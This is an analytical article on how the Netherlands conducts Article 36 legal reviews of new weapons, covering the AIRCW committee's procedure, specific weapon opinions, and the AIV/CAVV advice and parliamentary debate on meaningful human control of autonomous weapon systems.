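# Dutch legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36 and the AIV/CAVV advice on autonomous systems

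## The duty to review new weapons and the Dutch bodies involved

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, requires every state party to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review, or weapon review. In the Netherlands, a Ministry of Defence committee known by its Dutch initials, AIRCW, has been responsible for these reviews since 1978. Two independent advisory councils, the AIV for foreign policy and the CAVV for international law, examined weapons that select and attack targets by themselves in 2015 and 2021. Both times, they asked the government to strengthen its reviews of them.

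### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state to make its determination during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that this covers everything from the first concept to the purchase contract. A country that designs weapons must review them at the design stage and again as prototypes, even if it only intends to export them. A country that buys weapons off the shelf must also do its own review. A weapon is "new" if it is new to the state concerned, so a decades-old design counts if the armed forces are getting it for the first time.

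The review covers a "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawand reads this broadly to include both lethal and non-lethal weapons, as well as the tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures under which soldiers will use them. A modification that alters how an existing weapon functions calls for a new review. On this reading, a software update that changes how a system selects targets could require a new review, even if the hardware passed one years before. Joining a treaty that affects weapons the state already owns could also require one.

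The state must then determine whether the law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances", so the answer need not be a plain yes or no. Lawand gives the example of a munition with a very wide destructive radius, which might be lawful against an isolated target but very hard to use lawfully against one surrounded by civilians. Reviewers can approve such a weapon with conditions, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement. Reviewers assess the weapon's "normal or expected use", in the words of the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, and need not consider every possible misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused.

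A state must review a new weapon against the Protocol and "any other rule of international law" that applies to that state. Two states can therefore correctly reach different conclusions about the same anti-personnel mine if only one of them has joined the treaty banning such mines. Some states also consider law that is still developing, to avoid buying a weapon that a treaty will soon ban. The Netherlands is one of them, because the AIRCW's mandate covers developing as well as existing law.

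Article 36 prescribes no review procedure, so each state decides who conducts reviews and how. Some delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol wanted an international committee to assess weapons, but the treaty created none, and each state assesses its own. Other parties may ask a state how its procedure works, but they have no right to see the results, and international law does not require states to publish them. When Lawand wrote, only six states, including the Netherlands, had given the ICRC the documents that set up their review systems. France and the United Kingdom had told the ICRC that they carried out reviews but had not released their instructions.

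### The rules a weapon has to meet

Lawand describes the legal test as a series of steps. Reviewers first check whether a treaty that binds their state, or customary law, bans or restricts the particular kind of weapon. Such rules cover poison, biological and chemical weapons, and lasers designed to blind permanently. Several of them are in protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have also been discussing autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s. In 2021 the two Dutch councils found no rule that explicitly prohibited autonomous weapons, so this first step settled little about whether they were lawful.

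Reviewers next apply general rules that cover every weapon. One protects combatants by forbidding weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Under this rule, reviewers weigh the expected wounds, the death rate and the chances of treatment against the military purpose. How the weapon found its target seldom matters here, because the rule concerns what a munition does to a body.

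Autonomy matters most for the ban on indiscriminate weapons. A weapon can breach this ban because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or because nobody can contain its effects. The AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) illustrates the second case with a computer virus that disables both an enemy's military communications and the emergency services' network. The evidence for this part of a review is largely technical: the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rate, and the area the weapon covers. A separate rule protects the natural environment: a state may not use a weapon or tactic if it intends or can foresee environmental harm that is widespread, long-term and severe. The damage must meet all three criteria, which sets a high bar.

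If no treaty or customary rule covers the weapon, the Martens Clause still applies. The clause dates from the Hague peace conferences and places civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in such cases. How far it can restrict a weapon on its own is disputed. Lawand treats it as a possible ground for rejecting a weapon that no existing rule covers, if the weapon in itself violates those principles. In 2015 the AIV and CAVV gave it a smaller role, as a general reminder that customary law and humanitarian principles still apply where treaties do not. They found no rule in customary law, and none that could be derived from the founding principles of international humanitarian law, that would prohibit an autonomous weapon from using lethal force. Anyone who argues that machines should never kill people has to rebut that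 finding or show that public conscience has since changed.

An Article 36 review assesses the weapon itself, while commanders in the field decide whether a particular attack is lawful. They must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A precise rifle remains a lawful weapon even when a soldier breaks the law by aiming it at a civilian, whereas poison is unlawful whoever the victim is. The AIV and CAVV applied this distinction to autonomous weapons in 2015 and concluded that such weapons were not unlawful as a class, so reviewers would have to judge each system separately.

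Dutch reviews likewise concern the armed forces' possession of a weapon, not its use in a specific operation, as J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the AIRCW's secretary, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). This distinction is harder to maintain for autonomous weapons. The decision to use force is made earlier, when a commander activates the system rather than when it fires, and whether that decision is lawful depends on how predictably the system behaves afterwards. Some of what a commander would once have judged on the spot therefore depends on the properties of the equipment, which a review examines.

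### The AIRCW, the AIV and the CAVV

Of the Dutch bodies with similar names in English, only the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons (AIRCW) reviews weapons. The Minister of Defence created it by ministerial decision on 5 May 1978, and later ministers re-established it in 2007 and 2014 to fit reorganisations of the ministry. The decision now in force, the *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (2014), published in the Staatscourant, appoints senior defence officials and commanders as members by virtue of their office. The committee advises the minister on request or on its own initiative. "Conventional" in its title has an unusually wide meaning that covers every weapon that is not nuclear. According to Boddens Hosang, the word mirrors a declaration that the Netherlands made when it ratified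 the Protocol.

The AIV and the CAVV are outside the ministry, and each was founded by its own act of 1998. Both advise the government and both houses of parliament. The AIV, or Advisory Council on International Affairs, covers human rights, peace and security, development cooperation and European integration, as the Staatsblad's *Wet op de Adviesraad internationale vraagstukken* (1998) sets out. The CAVV, now called the Advisory Committee on Public International Law in English, answers general questions of international law and leaves fact-finding to others, so judging a particular missile would fall outside its role. Both bodies can tell the government how it ought to organise the reviews and what law applies, but neither approves or rejects weapons.

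Members of the CAVV are appointed by royal decree, on the proposal of the Minister of Foreign Affairs, for their expertise in international law. A recent decree, the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de samenstelling van de Commissie van advies inzake volkenrechtelijke vraagstukken* (2026), reappointed one member for four years. AIV members are ordinarily appointed by royal decree too. The foreign minister, in agreement with the other ministers concerned, also chooses the chairs of the AIV's permanent committees and may add up to fifteen outside experts to them. The government therefore helps decide who serves on both councils, although their advice is independent.

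The *Kaderwet adviescolleges* (Eerste Kamer), the general law on such bodies, requires ministers to respond to that advice. The responsible minister has three months from receipt to tell both houses of parliament the government's position on policy advice the minister requested. If the minister misses the deadline, parliament must receive a reasoned explanation. The government does not have to agree with the advice. The AIRCW's advice goes to the Minister of Defence, and no statute provides for a comparable exchange with parliament about it.

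### Two reports and two replies

The councils worked through a joint committee on both occasions, each time with a retired lieutenant general in the chair. The main dates are these:

- **April 2015:** the Ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence ask for advice on autonomous weapons.
- **2 and 12 October 2015:** the AIV and then the CAVV adopt the first report.
- **4 March 2016:** the government responds.
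- **30 June 2020:** the government asks for an update.
- **3 December 2021:** the councils issue the second report, AIV and CAVV's *Autonome wapensystemen* (2021).
- **17 June 2022:** the government responds.

The English version of the second report is dated 11 April 2022, which is why some writers place it a year late. Ministers received the report on 8 December 2021, so the three-month deadline for the government's reply was 8 March. A week after the deadline, they told the lower house in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022) that the ministries needed more time to agree on a text and would reply in mid-April. The Tweede Kamer paper containing the reply is dated two months after that target.

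### Why "autonomous" changed its meaning

The councils changed their vocabulary between the two reports, so the same equipment can fall into different categories depending on which report is used. In 2015 they defined an autonomous weapon as one that "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention, after people have decided to deploy it, and whose attack nobody can stop once it has begun. This definition excludes a drone that flies and refuels itself if a person chooses its targets. It also excludes a weapon that finds its own targets if an operator can still call off the attack.

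The councils based that definition on a distinction then common in the literature. With a human "in the loop", a person selects the target and the weapon engages it; the councils called these weapons semi-autonomous. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can stop the attack after activation, and only these weapons met the 2015 definition. Even then, people set the objectives, choose the weapon and plan its use, as part of a targeting process the councils called the wider loop. They reserved the term "fully autonomous" for a hypothetical machine that would also run the wider loop, including setting the military objective, and they thought it unlikely that anyone would develop one within the next few decades.

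AIV and CAVV's later report, published in English as *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), drops the loop terms, which the councils said had not helped international talks. It distinguishes fully autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without human involvement, from semi-autonomous systems, which leave some human control. The government's English text calls the second group "partially autonomous". Confusingly, the councils also said they were keeping their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon.

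The Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun on Dutch frigates, shows the mismatch. It detects incoming missiles and shoots them down faster than a sailor could approve each shot. An operator supervises it and can shut it off, though perhaps only after it has fired at the wrong target. In 2015 this supervision counted as having a human on the loop, so the Goalkeeper did not qualify as an autonomous weapon. It did not qualify as semi-autonomous either, because no person picked the individual target. In 2021 the councils listed it as semi-autonomous, although the gun had not changed.

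The Israeli Harpy moves further. It is a munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radar and attacks what it finds.

| System | 2015 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Human on the loop; not an autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous |
| Harpy | Human out of the loop; an autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous |
| Hypothetical self-learning system that sets its own objectives | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |

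The Harpy's new label is based on a French defence ethics committee's concept of partially autonomous weapons, which cannot rewrite their own programmed criteria or start using lethal force without a human. But the second report also adopts a five-level scale of autonomy. At the top level, a fully autonomous weapon selects targets and attacks on the basis of goals set at activation, "without further human involvement", which fairly describes a Harpy. The councils hold that fully autonomous systems cannot comply with international humanitarian law and that semi-autonomous ones can, if people keep enough control over them. A reviewer assessing a Harpy-like munition could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same report.

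## How the Dutch review works

For most of its first three decades, the AIRCW had little to do. The Netherlands rarely developed its own weapons and usually bought them from countries that already used them, so officials assumed the seller had reviewed them. Defence minister Eimert van Middelkoop described this habit in the Staatscourant, in the explanatory note to his December 2007 decision re-establishing the committee.

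Van Middelkoop thought that relying on the seller was no longer always enough. Recent conflicts had shown that countries disagreed about when the law of war applies and what some of its rules mean, so a weapon could be lawful for the seller but unlawful for the buyer. Police and military work had also begun to overlap. Police may use some ammunition at home that soldiers may not use in war, so someone had to check it before Dutch troops took it abroad.

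The June 2014 decision (Staatscourant 2014, no. 16746) changed the committee's membership but not its work. Boddens Hosang called it the most recent decision in a March 2024 Lieber Institute article, and no later one appears to have replaced it.

The dates do not fit well with Boddens Hosang's explanation that the word "conventional" echoes the declaration the Netherlands made when it ratified the Protocol. Ratification came in 1987, yet van Middelkoop cited the 1978 decision under a title that already contained the word. Either the ministry anticipated the declaration, or van Middelkoop gave the old decision the committee's later name. Germany made a similar declaration, but it excludes chemical and biological weapons from Article 36 as well as nuclear ones, according to the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey of nine countries for the Stockholm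 International Peace Research Institute.

### From a request to the minister's decision

A working group under the committee does the research. A review begins when someone in the ministry asks for one or when the working group starts one itself. Procurement staff should consult the group while they define what the armed forces need, and again when they choose a product, before they ask for quotations or commit to anything. Minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert justified this timing in the 2014 Staatscourant text by noting that changing or cancelling a purchase later could lead to claims for damages. The system depends on the reviewers hearing about purchases in time, so each member of the working group has to watch for new weapons in their own part of the organisation.

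The group then collects information from manufacturers, other states, academic publications and tests, according to *Article 36 Reviews* (Boddens Hosang, 2020), a presentation on Dutch practice. The quality of this evidence varies a good deal. *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik, 2022), one of the group's published opinions, covers the M1156, a kit that adds GPS guidance to artillery shells. Its only references are three public websites, one of them Wikipedia.

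The group writes a first draft, takes comments from subject experts and discusses the text until all its members agree. The draft then goes to the committee, mostly through an electronic workflow system. The committee must be unanimous, and the Chief of Defence approves the opinion once the other members have agreed. The minister receives the opinion as advice and makes a decision that binds the entire armed forces. The committee's secretary ensures that the decision is carried out, on behalf of the Chief of Defence.

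A review can end in approval, conditional approval, or rejection, with no formal appeal. The ministry told Boulanin and Verbruggen that reviewers warn the requesting party early if rejection is likely, so that it can withdraw the request or propose an alternative. Few published rejections would therefore not prove that reviewers rarely object. Reviewers can also reopen an old opinion, and they extensively rewrote one in 2015.

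### Who decides, and how independent they are

The formal membership dates from 2014. Boddens Hosang's 2020 presentation gives a slightly different one, perhaps because he simplified it for a slide.

| Tier | 2014 decision | 2020 presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Chief of Defence (chair), Director of Legal Affairs (deputy chair), head of policy, director of the Defence Materiel Organisation, commander of the Defence Healthcare Organisation | Chief of Defence (chair), Director of Legal Affairs (deputy chair), head of policy, Defence Medical Adviser |
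| Working group | Legal Affairs (chair); policy, operational readiness, plans, materiel and healthcare; army, navy, air force and Royal Marechaussee | Legal Affairs (chair); policy, operational readiness, healthcare and the ammunition service; the armed services |

The working group includes a medical member, whose expertise matters because the rule on unnecessary suffering concerns wounds and their treatment, and representatives of the services, who know how their people will use a weapon. The committee's members have the authority to order their own departments to comply. Both bodies may consult outsiders, for instance from TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation. Because the review is internal, reviewers can see classified specifications and manufacturers' trade secrets more easily than an outside panel could.

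The ministry judges its own purchases, which is an obvious drawback. The country's most senior officer chairs the committee that assesses weapons for the forces that officer commands, and under the 2014 decision the head of the procurement organisation is also a member. The lawyer who chairs the working group is also the committee's secretary, and so helps both to produce the advice and to carry it out. Boddens Hosang, who has held both posts, listed "independence and integrity" among the challenges and experiences he described in 2020.

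Outsiders have also lost some influence. In 2007, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave up its option of appointing permanent members, preferring to send someone when the subject called for it. The 2014 decision lets invited experts only advise, whereas the 2007 decision let them take part in decisions. It also dropped the requirement that the committee report to the minister annually.

Unanimity offers some protection, because the legal director or the medical member can block an opinion that the Chief of Defence favours. But it can also hide disagreement, because the Dutch decision has no provision for reporting different views, so members have to settle their differences before the minister receives anything. In Belgium, if the review commission cannot agree, its advice to the Chief of Defence sets out the different views.

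The timing of reviews gives more cause for concern. The working group listed the Netherlands as an existing user in its opinions on a guided rocket, fragmenting ammunition, a longer-range artillery shell, the M1156 kit and the GPS-guided Excalibur shell. Some of these reviews may belong to a backlog, since the ministry decided in 2007 to review weapons in service retrospectively, with 1 January 2000 as the baseline. Still, a weapon is much harder to reject once the army has it in its depots. There is no record of a commander distorting an opinion, but some of the people who sign off on the advice would have to admit to an expensive mistake if such a weapon were rejected.

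### What counts as a weapon to review

The committee treats anything introduced after 2000 as "new". A modification counts as new if it alters the effect on the target. Read literally, this rule would exclude the M1156 kit, because a shell fitted with it explodes in the same way as one without. The working group reviewed the kit anyway and treated the gain in precision as the only relevant change. Practice therefore seems broader than the rule, which leaves some doubt about whether software updates that change how a system picks its targets would be reviewed.

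Boddens Hosang defined "means" of warfare broadly to include all devices intended to cause harm or damage, or to use force on a target or restrain it, and all devices that soldiers launch, fire or eject towards a target. "Methods" have received much less attention. In 2007 the minister wanted working group members to submit new doctrine for review before it was approved. By 2014 Hennis-Plasschaert acknowledged that the committee ought formally to review every new tactic or doctrine but in practice did not. A separate doctrine council handles formal doctrine, and commanders' legal advisers judge one-off methods, often in a hurry. By September 2020 the only method the committee had reviewed was cyber.

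The committee does not review platforms, such as aircraft and ships, in isolation. Its opinion on the Excalibur shell helps to explain why. The working group considered the shell separately from the howitzer that fires it, and assessed only the features that distinguished this shell from others. It did not ask whether long-range artillery fire was acceptable in general.

The Ministry of Justice handles weapons for domestic policing and coordinates with the working group. The Royal Marechaussee complicates this division because it is a branch of the armed forces that also does civilian police work. When the working group assessed an extendable baton for soldiers and civilian guards, it noted that Marechaussee officers on police duty are subject to the police's equipment rules. It also checked Dutch weapons law and concluded that the baton was not a prohibited cosh because it had no spring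 action or weighted end.

Reviews cover human rights law and arms control treaties as well as international humanitarian law. They also consider environmental damage and the likely political reaction, while a different part of the ministry checks the health and safety of the people who will use the weapon. The working group reviewed 20 mm and 35 mm rounds that break into tungsten fragments and found no breach of the environmental rule. But it warned that a parliamentary motion seeking an international moratorium on heavy-metal munitions covered the 35 mm round because the round contained nickel. It approved both rounds, subject to further health and environmental checks, and suggested that the forces could record their use of the 35 mm round if the issue came up.

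An unarmed surveillance drone would need no review under these rules, because it is a platform that does not cause harm or fire anything. If the air force later armed it with a missile that was new to the Netherlands, the committee would have to review the missile. It is less clear whether the committee would have to review a missile it had already approved for helicopters. A strict reading would require no second review, because the missile's effect on the target would be the same, even if the drone's sensors and its procedures for finding a target were quite different. However, the words "in isolation" leave room to assess the drone and missile together, which seems the better reading.

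The definitions are harder to apply to cyber operations. If a unit wanted to disable an enemy's air-defence network with malicious code, the committee could review the technique, because the code is intended to cause damage and the committee has treated cyber as a method of warfare. The commander's legal adviser would judge the particular operation, including the risk that the code would spread to a hospital. Code that only copies enemy files probably needs no review, since it neither damages nor restrains anything. The two cases are hard to separate because an intruder can often use the same access first to steal data and later to destroy it.

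### What an approval certifies

An approval means that the armed forces can use a weapon lawfully, but it does not guarantee that they will. In 2016 members of the Socialist Party asked whether landmines and cluster bombs had passed national reviews before treaties banned them, and what that implied about the reliability of such reviews. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), the ministers confirmed that these weapons had passed such reviews but did not name the countries involved, so their answer does not establish that the AIRCW had approved them.

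The ministers explained that no ban existed at the time, and that the later bans came mainly because certain countries had often used the weapons in ways others considered unlawful. Like the two councils, they distinguished a weapon from its use. They gave the example of a simple firearm, which reviewers would usually approve. Moral or social opinion may also turn against a weapon after its approval, in which case reviewers apply the new ban from then on.

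This is a good answer about firearms but a less convincing one about landmines. In their next reply, the ministers wrote that states had banned anti-personnel mines because of their effects, such as unnecessary suffering or a failure to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Those are properties of the weapon, which a review is supposed to catch. Either a soldier or a civilian can set off a mine, however carefully an army lays it. The absence of a ban does not fully excuse a Dutch review either, because the AIRCW's mandate extends to developing law.

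If a weapon is lawful but easy to misuse, the Dutch approve it with conditions. The ministers said that reviewers can tie an approval to specific rules of use. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that, by 2017, very few weapons had passed without conditions or restrictions. The ministry puts the conditions into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence, which bind all the armed forces.

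The Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik's *Advies ter zake gebruik van* the FN-303 sets fifteen conditions for using this compressed-air launcher, which the Marechaussee wanted for riot control. One of TNO's 39 test shots, fired from three metres away, tore the simulated skin. At that distance the projectiles delivered about 0.13 joules per square millimetre, which was above the 0.1 at which the Dutch police's purchasing body expected skin to tear, but below TNO's own threshold, equivalent to 0.22. The working group judged the risk small but real. It acknowledged that it lacked the data and capacity to calculate the risk of internal injury, and relied on published assessments instead.

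The conditions are based on those findings. Soldiers must be trained before they use the launcher, may not fire from closer than three metres, and may never aim at the head, neck or groin. They may not use it against visibly pregnant women, or against people who are visibly younger than 12 or older than 65. The distance and age limits depend heavily on how well soldiers can estimate both during a riot. After every two shots, soldiers must reconsider whether to continue and aim again, and they must report each use to their commander. The reviewers planned to evaluate the conditions after a year.

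### A guided rocket from start to finish

The opinion on the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS) is shorter and concerns a weapon for combat. The question was whether the Dutch armed forces could use this kit, made by BAE Systems, to add laser guidance to the unguided 70 mm rockets on their Apache helicopters. The kit steers the rocket towards a point that someone has marked with a laser, and does not choose targets itself.

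The working group cited two documents, the manufacturer's datasheet and a 2017 US Army airworthiness memorandum. The kit uses the rocket's existing motor and warhead, so it does not change the rocket's maximum range or the wounds it causes. Unnecessary suffering therefore needed little analysis, and the group concentrated on the Protocol's rules for protecting civilians from attack. Better accuracy should reduce harm to bystanders, so the group concluded that the kit made these rules easier to obey. It also compared the kit with the Hellfire, a larger guided missile that the Apache can carry. The Hellfire has a bigger blast and cost about $70,000, compared with $22,000 for the APKWS.

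According to the US Army memorandum, if ground crews set the kit incorrectly while loading, the guidance fails and the rocket follows a different path from an ordinary unguided one. The working group recognised that this could make the rocket an indiscriminate weapon, which would reverse the group's legal conclusion. A review does not normally cover inexpert use, but the group considered the problem too important to leave out.

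The group therefore approved the APKWS on condition that the forces adopt adequate safeguards to ensure that crews set the kit carefully and that someone checks the settings. A second condition required further assessment of health, safety and environmental risks. The first condition is sensible but loose. The group did not say what safeguards would be adequate, and it did not estimate how often crews make the mistake or how far the rocket then strays.

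The opinions on artillery also rely on comparisons with weapons already in service. According to the working group, half of ordinary 155 mm shells fired at maximum range land more than about 260 metres from the aiming point. The M1156 kit cuts that distance to about 50 metres, and Excalibur to between 5 and 20. The group considered the Assegai shell's longer range of up to 39 kilometres legally irrelevant unless accuracy suffered. It approved the shell after calculating that it was no less accurate than standard ammunition. This reasoning rests on the assumption that the standard shell is lawful, although an error of 260 metres matters far more near a village than in open country. The working group did acknowledge the political sensitivity, because Dutch howitzer fire during the battle of Chora in Afghanistan had become the subject of a court case.

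## Meaningful human control as a test in the review

The AIRCW's opinions on guided rockets and shells concern munitions that a person aims, so reviewers could mostly ask whether the new weapon was more accurate than the old one. That comparison helps less with a weapon that picks its own targets. In 2015 the AIV and CAVV proposed also testing whether the use of such weapons is under meaningful human control.

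Campaigners promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" before governments took it up. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision, wanted people to control each attack. The Dutch councils applied the phrase to the whole process of planning and carrying out an attack, and most of the later dispute in the Netherlands was about that choice.

### The 2015 argument

Every attack must meet the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The AIV and CAVV argued that machines could not yet meet these requirements on their own, except in simple settings. Existing weapons could recognise a type of object, such as a radar or an incoming missile, but none could do the much harder task of telling a fighter in an armed group from a member who does not fight, or a civilian shooting at soldiers from one firing into the air at a wedding. The councils also thought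 it highly unlikely that machines would be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in most situations within ten years, because that judgement is partly subjective and depends on circumstances that change quickly.

Technical progress is a greater threat to this premise than to the others. The ten-year forecast ended in 2025, but the AIV and CAVV had already renewed it in their second report, without an end date. They thought it unlikely that algorithms would be able to balance humanity against military necessity in the future.

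The next premise is that people can make these judgements, provided they make them earlier. NATO divides targeting into six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. By the time someone activates the weapon in the fifth phase, people have decided what the forces may attack, chosen the weapon and estimated the harm to civilians. The weapon then finds individual targets, but only of the type, in the area and during the period that people have set. The councils called the weapon's own selection and attack of targets the narrow loop, and the six phases together the wider loop.

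The councils argue that control in the wider loop is enough if it is meaningful. They adopted three components of meaningful control from the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to use force lawfully. Third, designers and testers have prepared the weapon for realistic conditions, and instructors have trained its users for them. An operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, does not have meaningful control.

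The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, wanted a stricter standard, under which commanders would have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. The councils replied that people had fought without either since the invention of the catapult. A pilot who fires a missile at an enemy aircraft often never sees the aircraft and relies on instruments instead.

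The councils concluded that meaningful human control follows from existing law and needs no new treaty. Reviewers could use it as a benchmark and check whether a weapon's design left people enough control to comply with the law.

The councils' argument is weakest where it relies on an earlier judgement to justify a later attack. They wrote that attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be legitimate, but under their definition of an autonomous weapon, nobody can stop its attack once it has begun. Nobody can stop an artillery shell either, but it lands soon after firing, while a munition that circles in search of a target leaves much more time for the situation to change. The councils addressed this by restricting use to cases where it is "almost certain" that no violation will occur, for instance at sea or in sparsely populated areas. Lawful use therefore depends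 on a commander's forecast, and a review has to establish whether the weapon is predictable enough for the commander to make one.

### Recommendations 6, 7 and 8

Three of the councils' eleven recommendations applied this argument to weapons purchases. In Recommendation 6, the councils asked the government to apply the Article 36 procedure strictly to autonomous weapons, with meaningful human control as the benchmark. The AIRCW was to have a key role in advising on whether a particular weapon was compatible with existing and emerging law.

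In Recommendation 7, the councils wanted the government to insist on "morally responsible engineering" in design, an approach they took from Jeroen van den Hoven and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. Designers decide from the start which functions the machine will perform and who will be responsible for what. The system must also give people the relevant information in time and in a usable form. The councils noted that manufacturers could fit a data recorder so that investigators could work out why an attack had gone wrong.

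Recommendation 8 called for extensive tests under realistic conditions. In an example the councils borrowed from Article 36, a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus if someone used it in a populated area, a risk that tests on an empty range would not reveal.

Together, the recommendations imply that reviews need more evidence than the AIRCW has sometimes used. The Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik assessed the APKWS rocket kit from a datasheet and an airworthiness memorandum. Such documents may be adequate when a person marks the target with a laser, but they would not show how often a weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle or what its operator sees before launch.

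### The government's promise

Foreign minister Bert Koenders and defence minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert replied on 4 March 2016 in a letter included in the papers of the Tweede Kamer. They accepted the councils' main conclusion, endorsed the concept of the wider loop, and treated recommendations 7 and 8 as existing policy. They went further on recommendation 6, promising that whenever the Netherlands acquired weapon systems with autonomous functions, the government would state explicitly that the AIRCW had reviewed them against international law.

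The green party GroenLinks had asked for a debate on principle before any purchase of autonomous weapons. In written answers of 30 May, also published by the Tweede Kamer, the ministers pointed instead to the letters that parliament receives under the Defence Materiel Process, the ministry's procedure for large purchases. At the time, parliament received a letter explaining the need for each strategic project above €25 million and each politically sensitive one. The ministers said that letters about systems with autonomous functions would mention the review from then on.

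The promise covers "autonomous functions", which includes more equipment than the councils' 2015 definition and, on an ordinary reading, would include a successor to the Goalkeeper gun, which a sailor can switch off. But parliament would learn only that a review had taken place, not what conditions the reviewers had set. There might be no letter about a small batch of cheap munitions unless the ministry considered it politically sensitive. The timing is also a problem, because a letter about a military need usually comes before anyone has chosen a product for the AIRCW to assess.

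Faster procurement leaves less time for a review. When buying systems to counter drones in combat, Defensie, the Dutch defence ministry, merged the letter on the need with the later one on the purchase so that it could make its first financial commitments in the first half of 2025. With one letter instead of several, a review has to be finished sooner if parliament is to hear of it before the ministry commits money. Defensie also plans to develop and produce long-range weapons with Dutch companies between 2027 and 2031, as part of a project to acquire unmanned systems. If those weapons have autonomous functions, the promise will apply to them. Because the Netherlands would be developing the weapons, its duty to review them would begin at the design stage.

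The AIRCW's opinions on guided rockets and shells reveal little about how it would apply the councils' test. A person chooses the target each time these weapons are used, so the reviewers did not have to decide how much human control before launch makes up for its absence afterwards.

### Is control before launch enough?

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that helped to found the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, thought the councils had broadened the concept so far that it meant nothing. The joint committee had consulted PAX's programme director, Miriam Struyk, while preparing the 2015 report. Within weeks of publication, PAX (2015) asked whether people wanted to hand life-and-death decisions to machines. *Killer robots* (2016), a brief PAX wrote after the ministers' reply, sets out its case against the wider loop.

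PAX objected mainly on practical grounds, because circumstances can change after launch. An enemy tank may drive into a town, civilians may flee towards it, or its crew may surrender, so an attack that was lawful when the commander approved it may be unlawful by the time the weapon strikes. PAX also asked who would limit the weapon's parameters, since it might search one street or a whole country, for an hour or a month, and its target description might be as loose as all men over 16. PAX therefore wanted people to control the selection of each target and the attack on it.

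Several parties took up these points in parliament. Labour (PvdA) asked whether the wider loop was too broad a category, and whether "autonomous" simply meant "without meaningful human control". GroenLinks wanted a person to at least supervise the weapon and be able to step in. The Socialist Party (SP) asked about a weapon that stays in the air for a long time while conditions below change.

The ministers held to the councils' position that a weapon could in principle select and attack targets autonomously if people had enough control before and after the critical phase and the use was lawful. They rejected the view that people must control the moment of attack, because weapons that select their own targets already existed. They said a commander who expected the battlefield to change in ways that could affect the mission would not use the weapon. The ministers conceded that very few scenarios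 would qualify with the technology of the time. They declined to draw an exact line between sufficient and insufficient control, since every situation differs.

The liberal party D66 asked whether people must always be able to intervene during an attack, and whether the Article 36 procedure should require this. The ministers said no, as they defined autonomous weapons on the assumption that nobody could intervene after launch. They said reviewers should instead examine whether, in certain circumstances, people would still have meaningful control in the wider loop.

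This answer is consistent, but it does not remove PAX's objection. PAX had pointed out that forecasts fail, and the ministers replied that commanders should attack only when they can make a good one. That works well for a weapon used against warships in open water, but badly for one used against vehicles near a town. The ministers also relied on a comparison with the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose definition of autonomous weapons resembled theirs. But they acknowledged that the ICRC considered it unclear whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control during the attack. No legal review can settle PAX's separate moral objection, because PAX would oppose leaving the decision to a machine even if the machine complied perfectly with the law.

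When GroenLinks asked about weapons that attack several times, the ministers said that people must have meaningful control over every attack. They considered repeated attacks by one weapon essentially the same as single attacks by several weapons. If so, a commander who launches a munition able to strike five vehicles needs grounds at launch for all five attacks, although the fifth may come long after the first.

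The government still held this position in July 2021. In reply to a policy paper by the D66 member Salima Belhaj, it told the Tweede Kamer that people must always be in the wider loop, and that this applied to target selection and the use of the weapon as well as to the broader process. On its own, this sounds closer to PAX's position, but the same passage refers to the letter of March 2016, so the government probably did not intend a change.

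### Control throughout a weapon's life

The councils' second report, later in 2021, spread control over more people and more time. The AIV and CAVV wrote that no single person should bear responsibility for it. The more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people should exercise control. A model that the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, drew up for the councils shows what this involves:

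- **Development:** companies write and test the software, and a state that develops the weapon reviews it. The design should protect human control and make it possible to hold people accountable.
- **Procurement:** the buyer tests, certifies and reviews the weapon, with the same aims.
- **Deployment:** commanders and operators exercise control, override the system where necessary and keep monitoring it. Maintenance also belongs here.

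In the model, weapon reviews take place only in the first two stages. The councils also wanted contracts to cover some of what a reviewer would need to examine, such as developers' efforts to reduce automation bias, which is operators' tendency to trust a machine's data too much.

They then proposed criteria for deciding how much autonomy is acceptable, drawing largely on the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

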